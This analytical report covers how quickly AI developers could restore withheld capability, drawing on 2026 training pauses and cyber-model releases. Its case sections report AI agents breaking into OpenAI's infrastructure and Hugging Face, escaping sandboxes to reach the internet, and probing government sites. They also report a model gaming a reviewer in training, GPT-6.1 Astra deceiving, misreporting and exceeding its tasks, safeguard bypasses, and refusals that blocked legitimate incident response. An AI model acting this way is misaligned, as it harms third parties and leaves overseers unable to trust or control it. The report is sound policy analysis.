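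A developer could also rent capacity. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Much of the rest will be under contract or spread over sites too small for a large run, and a developer that hadn't arranged access beforehand would have to negotiate for it during the emergency.

If a developer has to build a data center first, the training run becomes a small part of the wait. The fastest case is xAI's Colossus, which took 122 days from the start of work on site to completion, according to the investment firm BOND, citing xAI. But xAI put the chips in a former Electrolux factory. For a new building, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation to fit out the interior and install the racks and network, or longer if the cooling or power supply isn't ready.

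Estimates for building from bare land vary more. Epoch AI says that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), which reports on the same institute's data, gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Getting power may take longer than constructing the building. Lovely's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (2026) estimates that the shell takes 18 to 24 months in most US markets and cites the property company JLL's figure of a four-year average wait for power.

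The table adds the 127 days of training and testing to each of these waits.

| Source of the chips | Wait for the chips | Time to a tested model |
|---|---|---|
| A cluster the developer can use at once | none | about 4 months |
| An existing factory, at the speed of Colossus | 122 days | about 8 months |
| A new building with a finished roof | 150 days | about 9 months |
| Bare land | just over 1 to 3.6 years | about 1.4 to 4 years |
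| A US site with the average wait for power | 4 years | about 4.3 years |

Some of these times are probably too long for this purpose, because Epoch mostly tracks sites of a gigawatt or more. Pilz and colleagues put Colossus at about 300 megawatts in March 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, so a site of that size would cost about $13 billion. Large sites also open in phases, and a developer could begin training on the first phase. Epoch forecast that the Fairwater data centre would be completed 18 months after its first phase.

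Withdrawn plans and local bans can also lengthen the wait. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* reports that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion in Abilene, and that the town of Lordstown banned future data centres while OpenAI's project there was under way. Officials might speed up permits in an emergency, but any transformers and power lines not already on order would still have to be ordered and built.

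### Gains without a new large run

A developer that can't wait for a larger model can try to improve the one it has. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives the first systematic estimate of the gains. It reviews techniques applied after the initial training, such as giving a model a web browser, prompting it to work step by step, organising its work with an outside program, choosing the best of several answers, and fine-tuning it on data that models helped to produce.

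To compare such different techniques, they converted each improvement into a *compute-equivalent gain*. If a model with a browser scores as well on a test as a model trained with five times as much compute and no browser, the browser's gain is 5. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. When a technique required fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

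For the developer that stopped at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 1% of its training compute is 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The reference cluster could finish that in under two hours, and a cluster a tenth of the size could finish it in about 17 hours. In theory, a technique with a gain of 10 would close the gap with the rival in a day, not counting preparation and testing.

It would close the gap only on the test in question, since a technique that helps greatly with arithmetic may do nothing for biology. Davidson and colleagues worked from published results and ran no experiments of their own. The gains from different techniques also don't simply multiply, because two techniques may correct the same mistakes. The rival can use these techniques too, so they help a developer that needs to reach a fixed level of ability, such as finding a certain kind of software flaw, much more than one that has to match a competitor.

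The 2023 figures also describe models that had received little of this work. Developers have since made much of it a routine part of training. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, which Transformer attributes partly to more efficient ways of turning compute into performance. Current models therefore probably have less to gain from the same techniques, and OpenAI's attempts with gpt-oss had mixed results.

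These techniques also did not end the demand for larger runs. Epoch researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI later built Astra with its largest run. OpenAI would have had little reason to pay for that run if post-training could have supplied the same abilities.

A developer can use more computation per answer without any further training. The model with 650 billion parameters takes about a third as many operations per token as the one with 2 trillion, so the same chips can run about three times as many attempts with the smaller model. The number of attempts a developer can run is also growing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But if no program can identify the good attempts, as in open-ended research, a person has to read them all.

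### An omitted stage of specialised training

The time needed to add a capability is harder to predict when the developer has a large general model but left out the training for one field, as Anthropic did with cyber tasks for Claude Opus 5. If the developer already has good examples, fine-tuning may take only hours. Skills learned through practice need training environments, each with tasks, a way to score them, and a closed computer system, or sandbox, to run them in.

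Once the environments are ready, the training run itself might be short. If one field made up a tenth of a programme as long as Beam's, its share would take about three days. Building and checking the environments can take much longer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and people had to decide each doubtful case. In April, the company froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month while it rebuilt the system around them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards a model could earn by cheating, and returned them to use only after repairing them.

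Faulty environments can also spoil a training run midway. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It had picked up the habit in environments that did have a reviewer. The company went back to a checkpoint from before the habit appeared and changed the environments. The loss was small only because someone noticed early and the checkpoint existed. With an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic did not detect the cheating until late in training.

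So a developer with tested environments might restore capability in a field left out of training within a week or two, while one starting without any would probably need months. Neither can be sure of the result. Cyber training also needs unusually secure sandboxes because the model practises breaking into computer systems, and in the summer of 2026 such sandboxes failed at OpenAI and at organisations testing Anthropic's models.

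### The training pauses of 2026

#### OpenAI in July and August

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI's agents had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

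OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first halted the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It restored a more limited way of executing code "fairly quickly" and then decided, workload by workload, what could resume. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI later wrote that the pause "did not halt all research". Safety work was among the first to move to the new, more secure systems.

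The largest planned reinforcement learning run took longer to restart. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted on 28 August, 39 days after the July shutdown. The shutdown may have delayed it by less than that, because the August statement calls the run "planned" and OpenAI has not said when it would otherwise have gone ahead. On 1 September, the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

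OpenAI admits to "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. A total can't be worked out from Astra's release either, because Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that its timing had been unclear even before the slowdown, so there is no earlier date to compare with 3 September.

Monitoring continues to use compute after the restart. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the model activity it monitors, though this varies. If generating attempts takes the same share of a reinforcement learning run as it did for Beam, monitoring every attempt at that rate would add four or five days to a four-week run on the same chips.

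#### Anthropic in August

Anthropic's pause was narrower. On 30 July, it reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests run by outside organisations. It stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own cyber evaluations, and paused the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It told Axios that it did this to gain time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

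By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation and most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments were still paused until a person could review them, and others until the program that watches for escapes was improved. Anthropic has not said whether the pause delayed the release of any model. If a developer can keep training on its safer environments, the delay to a model may be much shorter than the pause.

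#### OpenAI in September

The third pause began with a single run, which OpenAI stopped after an agent found a gap in the network filtering and reached the public internet on 20 September. The agent was supposed to search an offline copy of the web. OpenAI later extended the pause to "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, in a statement quoted by IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that news of the wider pause came on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer.

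The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that this pause ended on 1 October, when training restarted with internet access barred, though OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company described the pause as lasting 11 days. That matches the time from 20 September, when the first run stopped, to 1 October. If the wider pause began the day it was announced, it lasted about six days.

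OpenAI used that time to have teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it restarted. It has permanently stopped training the model involved in the September incident. By 17 November, less than seven weeks after the restart, Epoch AI had published tests of a new version, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI could evidently deliver new models soon after the pause, but much of this version's training may have happened before it.

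In all these cases, the developer still had its weights, chips and staff, and could resume most runs where they had stopped. Developers spent the pauses on repairs and security tests, which more chips would have done little to speed up. The pauses are therefore good evidence of how quickly a company can restart an interrupted run, but poor evidence of how quickly it could start a much larger one after a year without training.

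### Catching up after a longer pause

A developer that stops training may be able to return to scale quickly, because it can keep buying chips during the pause. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Methods may also improve in the meantime. Sevilla and colleagues' argument for starting a run later also implies that a late starter loses less ground than the length of the delay suggests.

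How much less depends on what the developer is trying to reach. Suppose it has the reference cluster, pauses for a year, and then wants either the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP model it had given up or a match for the rival, which has meanwhile increased its training compute fivefold and its methods threefold. Pretraining would take roughly this long:

| What the paused developer gained in the year | Days to train the model it gave up | Days to match the rival |
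|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times the chips and the rival's methods | 10 | 145 |
| 2.5 times the chips only | 29 | 434 |
| Neither | 72 | 1,085 |

If a developer goes back to train the model it gave up, new chips and methods save at most about two months, and it still needs weeks of reinforcement learning and testing afterward. It can't recover the lost year either way. Access to new methods changes the time it needs to match the rival by more than nine months, so the disagreement is largely about whether a developer can keep up with methods while it isn't training large models.

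If a developer pauses alone, it can read what others publish and hire people who have worked elsewhere, though companies keep much of their best work secret. If every developer pauses, chips will continue to accumulate, but there will be less new work to learn from, so progress in methods should slow for everyone. The rival would then also stop advancing, which makes the last column too pessimistic.

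Small experiments can continue during a pause, as they did at OpenAI in August, and a company can use the time to fix things it had neglected. Anthropic's month-long freeze on its environments probably made its later runs better. But some lessons seem to come only from a full run. Anthropic learned of its model's notes to an imaginary reviewer because it was training a frontier model at the time. A company with no such run would have found the problem later, perhaps during an emergency.

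Staff availability is another uncertainty. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. People who spend a few months on another project in the same company can resume their earlier work, but after a pause of a year or more, some of them may be working for the rival.

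## Case reports: restrictions loosened or kept on deployed models in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic loosened restraints on already trained models several times, nearly always in cybersecurity, where the skill defenders need to find flaws also helps criminals exploit them. Their announcements give the date customers got a less restricted model, but rarely the date someone decided to provide it. Outsiders can usually measure only the time between public events, and the work may have started well before the first one.

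### OpenAI's cyber models

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of restriction at which the company began offering GPT-5.5 on 7 May 2026. Ordinary users got the standard safeguards. Defenders vetted through the company's Trusted Access for Cyber programme got a looser deployment filter. A smaller group, responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, could also use a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

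OpenAI illustrated the levels with two requests, one to write a working demonstration of an already public flaw and one to try it on a live system. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declined the first request. The version for vetted users fulfilled the first but declined the second, which GPT-5.5-Cyber carried out.

OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5-Cyber was "primarily trained to be more permissive" and that it did not expect the model to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. The release is therefore close to a pure case of reducing trained refusals. It came two weeks after GPT-5.5. Neowin reports that OpenAI had released a similar variant, GPT-5.4-Cyber, the previous month, and that experience probably reduced the preparation needed.

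According to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), OpenAI was rolling out a later version of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June that was both more permissive and more capable. The new version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

#### Permission and skill in GPT-5.6-Cyber

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the next model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, on 10 August. OpenAI built it from its general model GPT-5.6 Sol and trained it to refuse less and to do better at certain specialised tasks. Vetted defenders could now apply for two levels of access. Daybreak Blue gives them general models, including Sol, without the cyber filter, and Daybreak Red the specially trained cyber models.

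OpenAI then measured how often each model responded to requests for advanced security work, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Restraints on advanced cyber requests | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | Filter and trained refusals | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Trained refusals | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Reduced trained refusals | 57.3% |
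| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Further reduced trained refusals | 95.0% |

OpenAI reported all four rates from an internal test it created to show how much less GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses. The rates measure responses, not successful attacks.

Removing the filter from Sol added only half a percentage point, because Sol's training still made it decline almost everything. Either restraint can block a request on its own, so removing one changes little while the other remains. The filter might have blocked most of these requests even if Sol had not declined them. The requests were also not the kind of work Daybreak Blue is for. Sol may help with incident response or a review of a company's own code, and then the filter would be the main obstacle.

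The rise from 2.0% to 95.0% reflects a change in what the model was allowed to do. Sol hardly ever attempted the work, so the rise can't be evidence that the model became better at it.

GPT-5.5-Cyber's 57.3% shows that a model trained to be permissive may still refuse many requests. Security researchers had complained to OpenAI about its persistent refusals, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had the same trouble with other companies' models. OpenAI may have left the refusals in place out of caution rather than because they were technically difficult to remove, since its researchers had removed nearly all refusals from gpt-oss a year earlier. In either case, a developer has to test a loosened model on the requests the developer expects in an emergency.

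In OpenAI's tests, the extra training given to GPT-5.6-Cyber improved some but not all of the skills it was aimed at. The model beat Sol on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, and on a test of finding unknown flaws and judging their severity. Sol did better on a test of finding flaws and writing reports about them, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports. Sol also did better on ExploitBench, a harder test of building attacks, when each model had 300 turns, but the gap narrowed at 600. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6-Cyber stayed below Critical, the higher of the company's two cybersecurity risk levels.

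Even these comparisons may reflect refusals as well as skill, as the released gpt-oss model's zero on biological threats did. OpenAI separated the two better when it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra, in November. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that, by the company's account, the model outperformed Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, including those that Astra did not refuse. On those tasks the advantage must come from training. GPT-6 Cyber also scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, but the two are built on different general models, so the cyber training can't explain the whole difference.

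#### What OpenAI had before its customers did

OpenAI had less restricted versions of its models before it offered them to anyone else. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July included GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that all of them had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes" and ran without the usual filter. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the start of the attack to 9 July, so a permissive Sol existed at least 32 days before OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber had no part in the attack, so the two were different models. The company doesn't explain how it reduced Sol's refusals.

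After GPT-5.6-Cyber finished training but before its release, OpenAI used it to find a serious flaw in the Chrome browser. By 10 August, the company's researchers had confirmed and reported the flaw, and Google had fixed it.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced the model of the same name on 5 November, and by the next day Mozilla had released fixes for many of the 81 serious Firefox flaws the model had found. OpenAI had also used it, along with other models, to look for ways out of the company's isolated test systems. If those were the tests OpenAI ran during its September pause, the model was working by 1 October, five weeks before any customer could use it.

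#### Tighter limits on stronger models

OpenAI's newer models came with tighter cybersecurity restrictions for ordinary users. The company reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, but the version it released on 3 September would not write even a demonstration of an attack, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*.

Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports a wider gap between what the model can do and what the public can use it for in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. In OpenAI's test on recently disclosed Chrome flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI says the new version is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for the security work its rules allow, because the company tightened the default restrictions.

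Trained refusals may also be getting easier to adjust. OpenAI writes in Astra's system card that it trained the model so that its refusals can be tightened for users flagged as high-risk. If the same mechanism could also loosen refusals, lifting them would be as quick as changing a setting, but OpenAI describes only making them stricter.

### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic restricted access more tightly than OpenAI. In spring 2026, it offered its model Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for defensive work under Project Glasswing. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) puts the number of organisations at about 40, whereas OpenAI was opening GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of developers.

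This difference came from the two companies' decisions about whom to trust, not from the models' abilities. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten runs and Mythos in three of ten, which is too small a difference to rank them. A short list of customers does not guarantee that nobody else gets access. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* mentions an investigation into reported unauthorised access to Mythos Preview.

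On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Like the later 5.1 versions, the two are the same model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved staff from other teams in the month before the release to double the number of people working on the safeguards needed to make Fable safe to offer.

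#### The suspension of Fable 5

Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June and barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

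The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. This is Anthropic's account, and the company had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter.

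Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When the filter stops a request, Fable passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and quicker warnings about bypasses, though the company does not say whether these promises were conditions for lifting the controls.

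The 18 days between the order and its removal went partly to building and testing a filter and partly to deciding whether to lift the order. Anthropic doesn't give the dates that would show how long each took. The government approved Mythos's return for a group of US organisations on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls on Fable. Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable, and Anthropic mentions no change to it, so the model was apparently ready all along and its customers waited two weeks only for permission.

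The weights stayed the same throughout. Anthropic withdrew the models within hours and restored Fable a day after it was allowed to. An administrative system for checking nationality, which Anthropic had not prepared, might have let its American customers keep working.

The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign-national employees. An order like this could bar some of the staff a developer is counting on to use a restricted model in an emergency.

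### GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI decided not to release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it said that it would not, because the model had failed to meet its safety standards in internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes inaccurately described what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

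In October OpenAI released a smaller relative, GPT-6.1 Terra, which had reached the Critical cyber level according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI kept the protections it had built for GPT-6 Astra and made Terra available to paying users and developers, so dangerous cyber skill alone was evidently not the obstacle to release. The protections can limit what users obtain from a capable model, but they don't make the model report honestly on its own work.

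Press reports disagreed on whether OpenAI had postponed GPT-6.1 Astra or cancelled it. Rai writes that OpenAI shelved it, while Moon (2026), citing the New York Times in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, writes that OpenAI cancelled it. By November, "cancelled" looked more accurate. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company instead released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement about GPT-6.1. It isn't clear whether GPT-6.2 is a repaired GPT-6.1 or a largely separate model, so the 50 days can't be taken as the time a repair takes.

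The replacement has not fully solved the problem of honest reporting. According to Infobae, OpenAI's safety documentation records that when the GPT-6.2 models report on their work, they more often leave out obstacles they ran into. OpenAI says it is investigating why.

If OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra's weights, its staff have a capable model, but it may exceed its instructions and misreport what it did. They might still use it for narrow tasks in a closed system where someone can check every result, though it would need more supervision than a model OpenAI had been willing to release.

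OpenAI restricted another model more tightly. It was an internal prototype, one of the models involved in the July attack, that was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and never meant for release. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it. Decryption is quick for anyone who holds the key, so most of the wait to use the model again would be spent deciding to do so and making it safe to run.

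### The refusals Hugging Face met in July

After the attack by OpenAI's models ended on 13 July, Hugging Face's security team had to reconstruct it from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the team first tried frontier models from commercial providers. The analysis required sending them large amounts of real attack material, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, in the company's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

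The team turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and did in hours what would usually have taken days. They ran the model on their own computers, so the attack data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in it, never left the company. Hugging Face doesn't say how much time passed between the first refusal and a working analysis with GLM-5.2.

The disclosure did not name the models that had failed, and Fortune (2026) at first described a single American model without naming it. A later Hugging Face report, quoted by Forlini, said that Anthropic's Opus and Fable "refused a large part of that work". The wording does not make clear whether a filter blocked the requests or the models themselves refused. Anthropic could lift a filter for one customer by changing a setting, but if training caused the refusals, Hugging Face would have needed a different model.

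Fable had returned two weeks earlier with its new filter, which Anthropic admitted would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding. The filter may have made matters worse for Hugging Face, though neither company says so.

#### The offer of a less restricted model

OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to less restricted models, but too late for the first analysis. OpenAI staff began to see signs of the escape over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, according to Forlini. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned its models were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, which Hugging Face had already done. By 21 July, eight days after the attack ended, OpenAI had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme. OpenAI acknowledges that Hugging Face had already begun its reconstruction with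 open models.

The offer came from a different company than the one whose models had refused. In its disclosure, Hugging Face says only that it was sharing its experience with the providers concerned, and mentions no offer of Mythos or any other less restricted Anthropic model.

OpenAI's trusted access programme had existed since at least May, and its approved uses included malware analysis. If Hugging Face had joined before the incident, it might have had a suitable OpenAI model from the first day. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident" on their own hardware. Running the model there also avoids sending stolen data to another company, which defenders would have to do under trusted access.

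Hugging Face probably did not need the most advanced model. Much of the work was reading a long log, sorting real damage from decoys and listing the credentials the attacker had touched. GLM-5.2 was good enough for that, and the team could use it without asking anyone for permission. For this kind of work, a weaker model that a team already has access to can be the better backup, though this case provides little evidence about emergencies that require the strongest model available.

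### Where the time went

The public dates give these waits for the people who wanted access:

| Less restricted or restored access | Counted from | Days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Release of GPT-5.5 | about 14 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Release of GPT-5.6 Sol in July | at most 40 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | First release of GPT-6 Astra | 63 |
| Mythos 5, for some US organisations | Suspension | 14, to approval |
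| Fable 5, for all users | Suspension | 19 |
| Trusted access for Hugging Face | Its public disclosure of the attack | at most 5 |

Decisions clearly took longer than the technical change for Mythos 5, because Anthropic reports no technical change. The same is probably true of Fable 5, although training and testing the new filter took some of the time.

The OpenAI cases are harder to judge. Experiments on smaller models suggest that reducing refusals takes little training, and OpenAI had a permissive Sol a month before its customers got GPT-5.6-Cyber. During that month OpenAI was also training a more skilled model, testing it against the Critical threshold and dealing with the July attack, so vetting and deliberation explain only part of the delay. OpenAI itself evidently waited much less time for a permissive model than the table suggests, and its wait may have been close to zero.

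The wait for a new cyber model grew from two weeks to nine between May and November. OpenAI may have become slower to loosen restrictions as its models became more dangerous, but three releases are too few to separate that from two other possible causes. The first model mainly received more permission, while the later ones also received extra skills, and OpenAI paused and rebuilt parts of its research systems between August and October.

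OpenAI's announcements don't give the dates when it decided to make each model, when training began and ended, or when testing finished. An outsider would need those dates to divide the waits properly. Work on a cyber variant could also have begun before the general model's release, which would make the table's figure too low.

OpenAI also doesn't say how long it takes to approve an applicant for Daybreak, though this may be most of the wait for a defender who applies during an attack. It checks applicants' identity, account security and intended use, and since 1 September has required hardware security keys for individual accounts. OpenAI approved Hugging Face in a few days at most, but the two were already working together on an attack that OpenAI's own models had carried out. A hospital or water company attacked by someone else might wait longer.

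## The argument for holding capability in reserve for an emergency

A developer that restrains its models may worry that someone less careful will build a dangerous AI, and that caution will have left it too weak to respond. One answer is that caution costs little, because the developer can lift the restraints when it needs to. OpenAI had permissive cyber models weeks before its customers did, so the idea is plausible. The full argument runs as follows:

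1. A cautious developer gives up some capability.
2. Much of that capability is only suppressed, so it remains in the weights of a model the developer holds.
3. Suppressed capability returns quickly once the developer lifts the restraint.
4. When someone else's dangerous AI appears, the developer will have enough warning to do this, and the unlocked model will be strong enough to match it.
5. Therefore, the developer can afford to be cautious now.

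The experiments with locked models and refusals are good evidence that suppressed capability returns quickly. It is less clear that most of the capability a cautious developer gives up is suppressed, or that recovering it would be enough in an emergency.

### Slowing down, with and without a reserve

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on his own behalf, uses "capability restraint" mainly to mean slowing the development of more powerful AI so that safety research has time to keep up. A company that is ahead can do this alone if it chooses to "burn a lead", which means using its head start for safety work until rivals catch up. A company can also do it alone by dropping out of the race and accepting that it will fall behind.

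Carlsmith does not propose an emergency reserve. His closest suggestion is that restraint should work in stages, and that the safety standard for starting the next stage might change if unapproved projects were catching up. A developer could then resume work sooner, but it would still have to develop the capability.

A reserve could still affect whether anyone agrees to slow down. Carlsmith describes two countries that could race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. One country puts the risk of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. With estimates like these, each country may prefer to hold back if it expects the other to, and to race if it expects the other to race.

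Carlsmith puts no values on the outcomes in which humanity survives. Suppose the country values a future it leads at 1, one its rival leads at 0.5, a shared one at 0.75 and extinction at 0, and that each side wins a race half the time. Suppose also that a reserve would let it rejoin a race late and recover half of what it lost by holding back. Its choices are then worth:

| The country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
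|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Hold back, no reserve | 0.675 | 0.2 |
| Hold back, with a reserve | 0.675 | 0.275 |

Without a reserve, holding back is the better choice only if the rival is at least 46% likely to do the same, and a reserve lowers that threshold to 30%. A reserve could therefore make caution easier to choose even if nobody ever used it. But the rival may have a reserve too, and its promise to hold back is less reliable if it can restart at short notice.

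### What the developer has actually gone without

A company that uses up its lead by not training its next model would have to train that model before using it in an emergency. That training took 72 days in the earlier example of a tenfold gap. The reserve argument is much stronger for filters and refusals, but those restraints are a small burden on the developer because they mostly limit other people.

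The developer's staff may already be using its strongest model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026. Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Employees who used the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

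Those figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people are often poor judges of their own productivity. But benchmark scores point the same way. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

Anthropic therefore has little capability left to unlock for AI research. Releasing its best model would give the capability to customers and competitors, but Anthropic's own researchers already have it. The company could still gain by moving chips from serving customers to its own work, or by allowing staff to do things it normally forbids, such as attacking another organisation's computers.

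Lifting restrictions might also restore some general performance. Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that most of the performance loss usually blamed on alignment training comes from restricting capabilities, and they cite models that refuse harmless requests. But gpt-oss did about equally well on general science questions with and without its refusals, so the gain is probably small.

### When unlocking would change the outcome

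Three levels of skill matter in a given field: the developer's restrained model (*R*), the same model unrestrained (*U*), and the dangerous AI (*D*). If the developer has to match its opponent, lifting the restraint makes the difference only when

*R < D ≤ U*

The developer's reserve is both needed and sufficient only if the opponent's strength falls between that of the restrained model and that of the unrestrained one.

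For cybersecurity work that a model refuses, *R* is close to zero and *U* may be high, so unlocking could matter a great deal. The clearest case is a stolen copy of the developer's own model. The thief can remove the copy's refusals, which puts a defender whose model still refuses at a disadvantage. Removing the refusals from the defender's model makes the two sides equal in skill again.

Lifting a model's refusals helps less against an AI trained with ten times as much compute. The unlocked model will attempt tasks it used to refuse, but it will still make the mistakes of a weaker model. Refusals also cover only some fields, so lifting them would do little for planning, persuasion or scientific research that the model was already willing to do.

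Defenders don't always have to match their opponent's capability, however. They may control the building, the power supply and the network, and they can repair software before anyone attacks it. Hugging Face's defenders got by with an open-weight model after commercial models had refused. This supports keeping a modest model ready more than it supports counting on winning an equal contest.

### Hours or months of warning

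In July 2026, the attack on Hugging Face ended five days before OpenAI's staff began to see signs that their own agents had escaped. Even reserve capability that could be unlocked instantly would have come too late to stop the attack, though a permissive model could still help investigate it.

A project that secretly trains a powerful model would take much longer. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leading developer stops and a rogue project has a fraction *s* of its compute, the project catches up after

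*catch-up time = halving time × log₂(1/s)*

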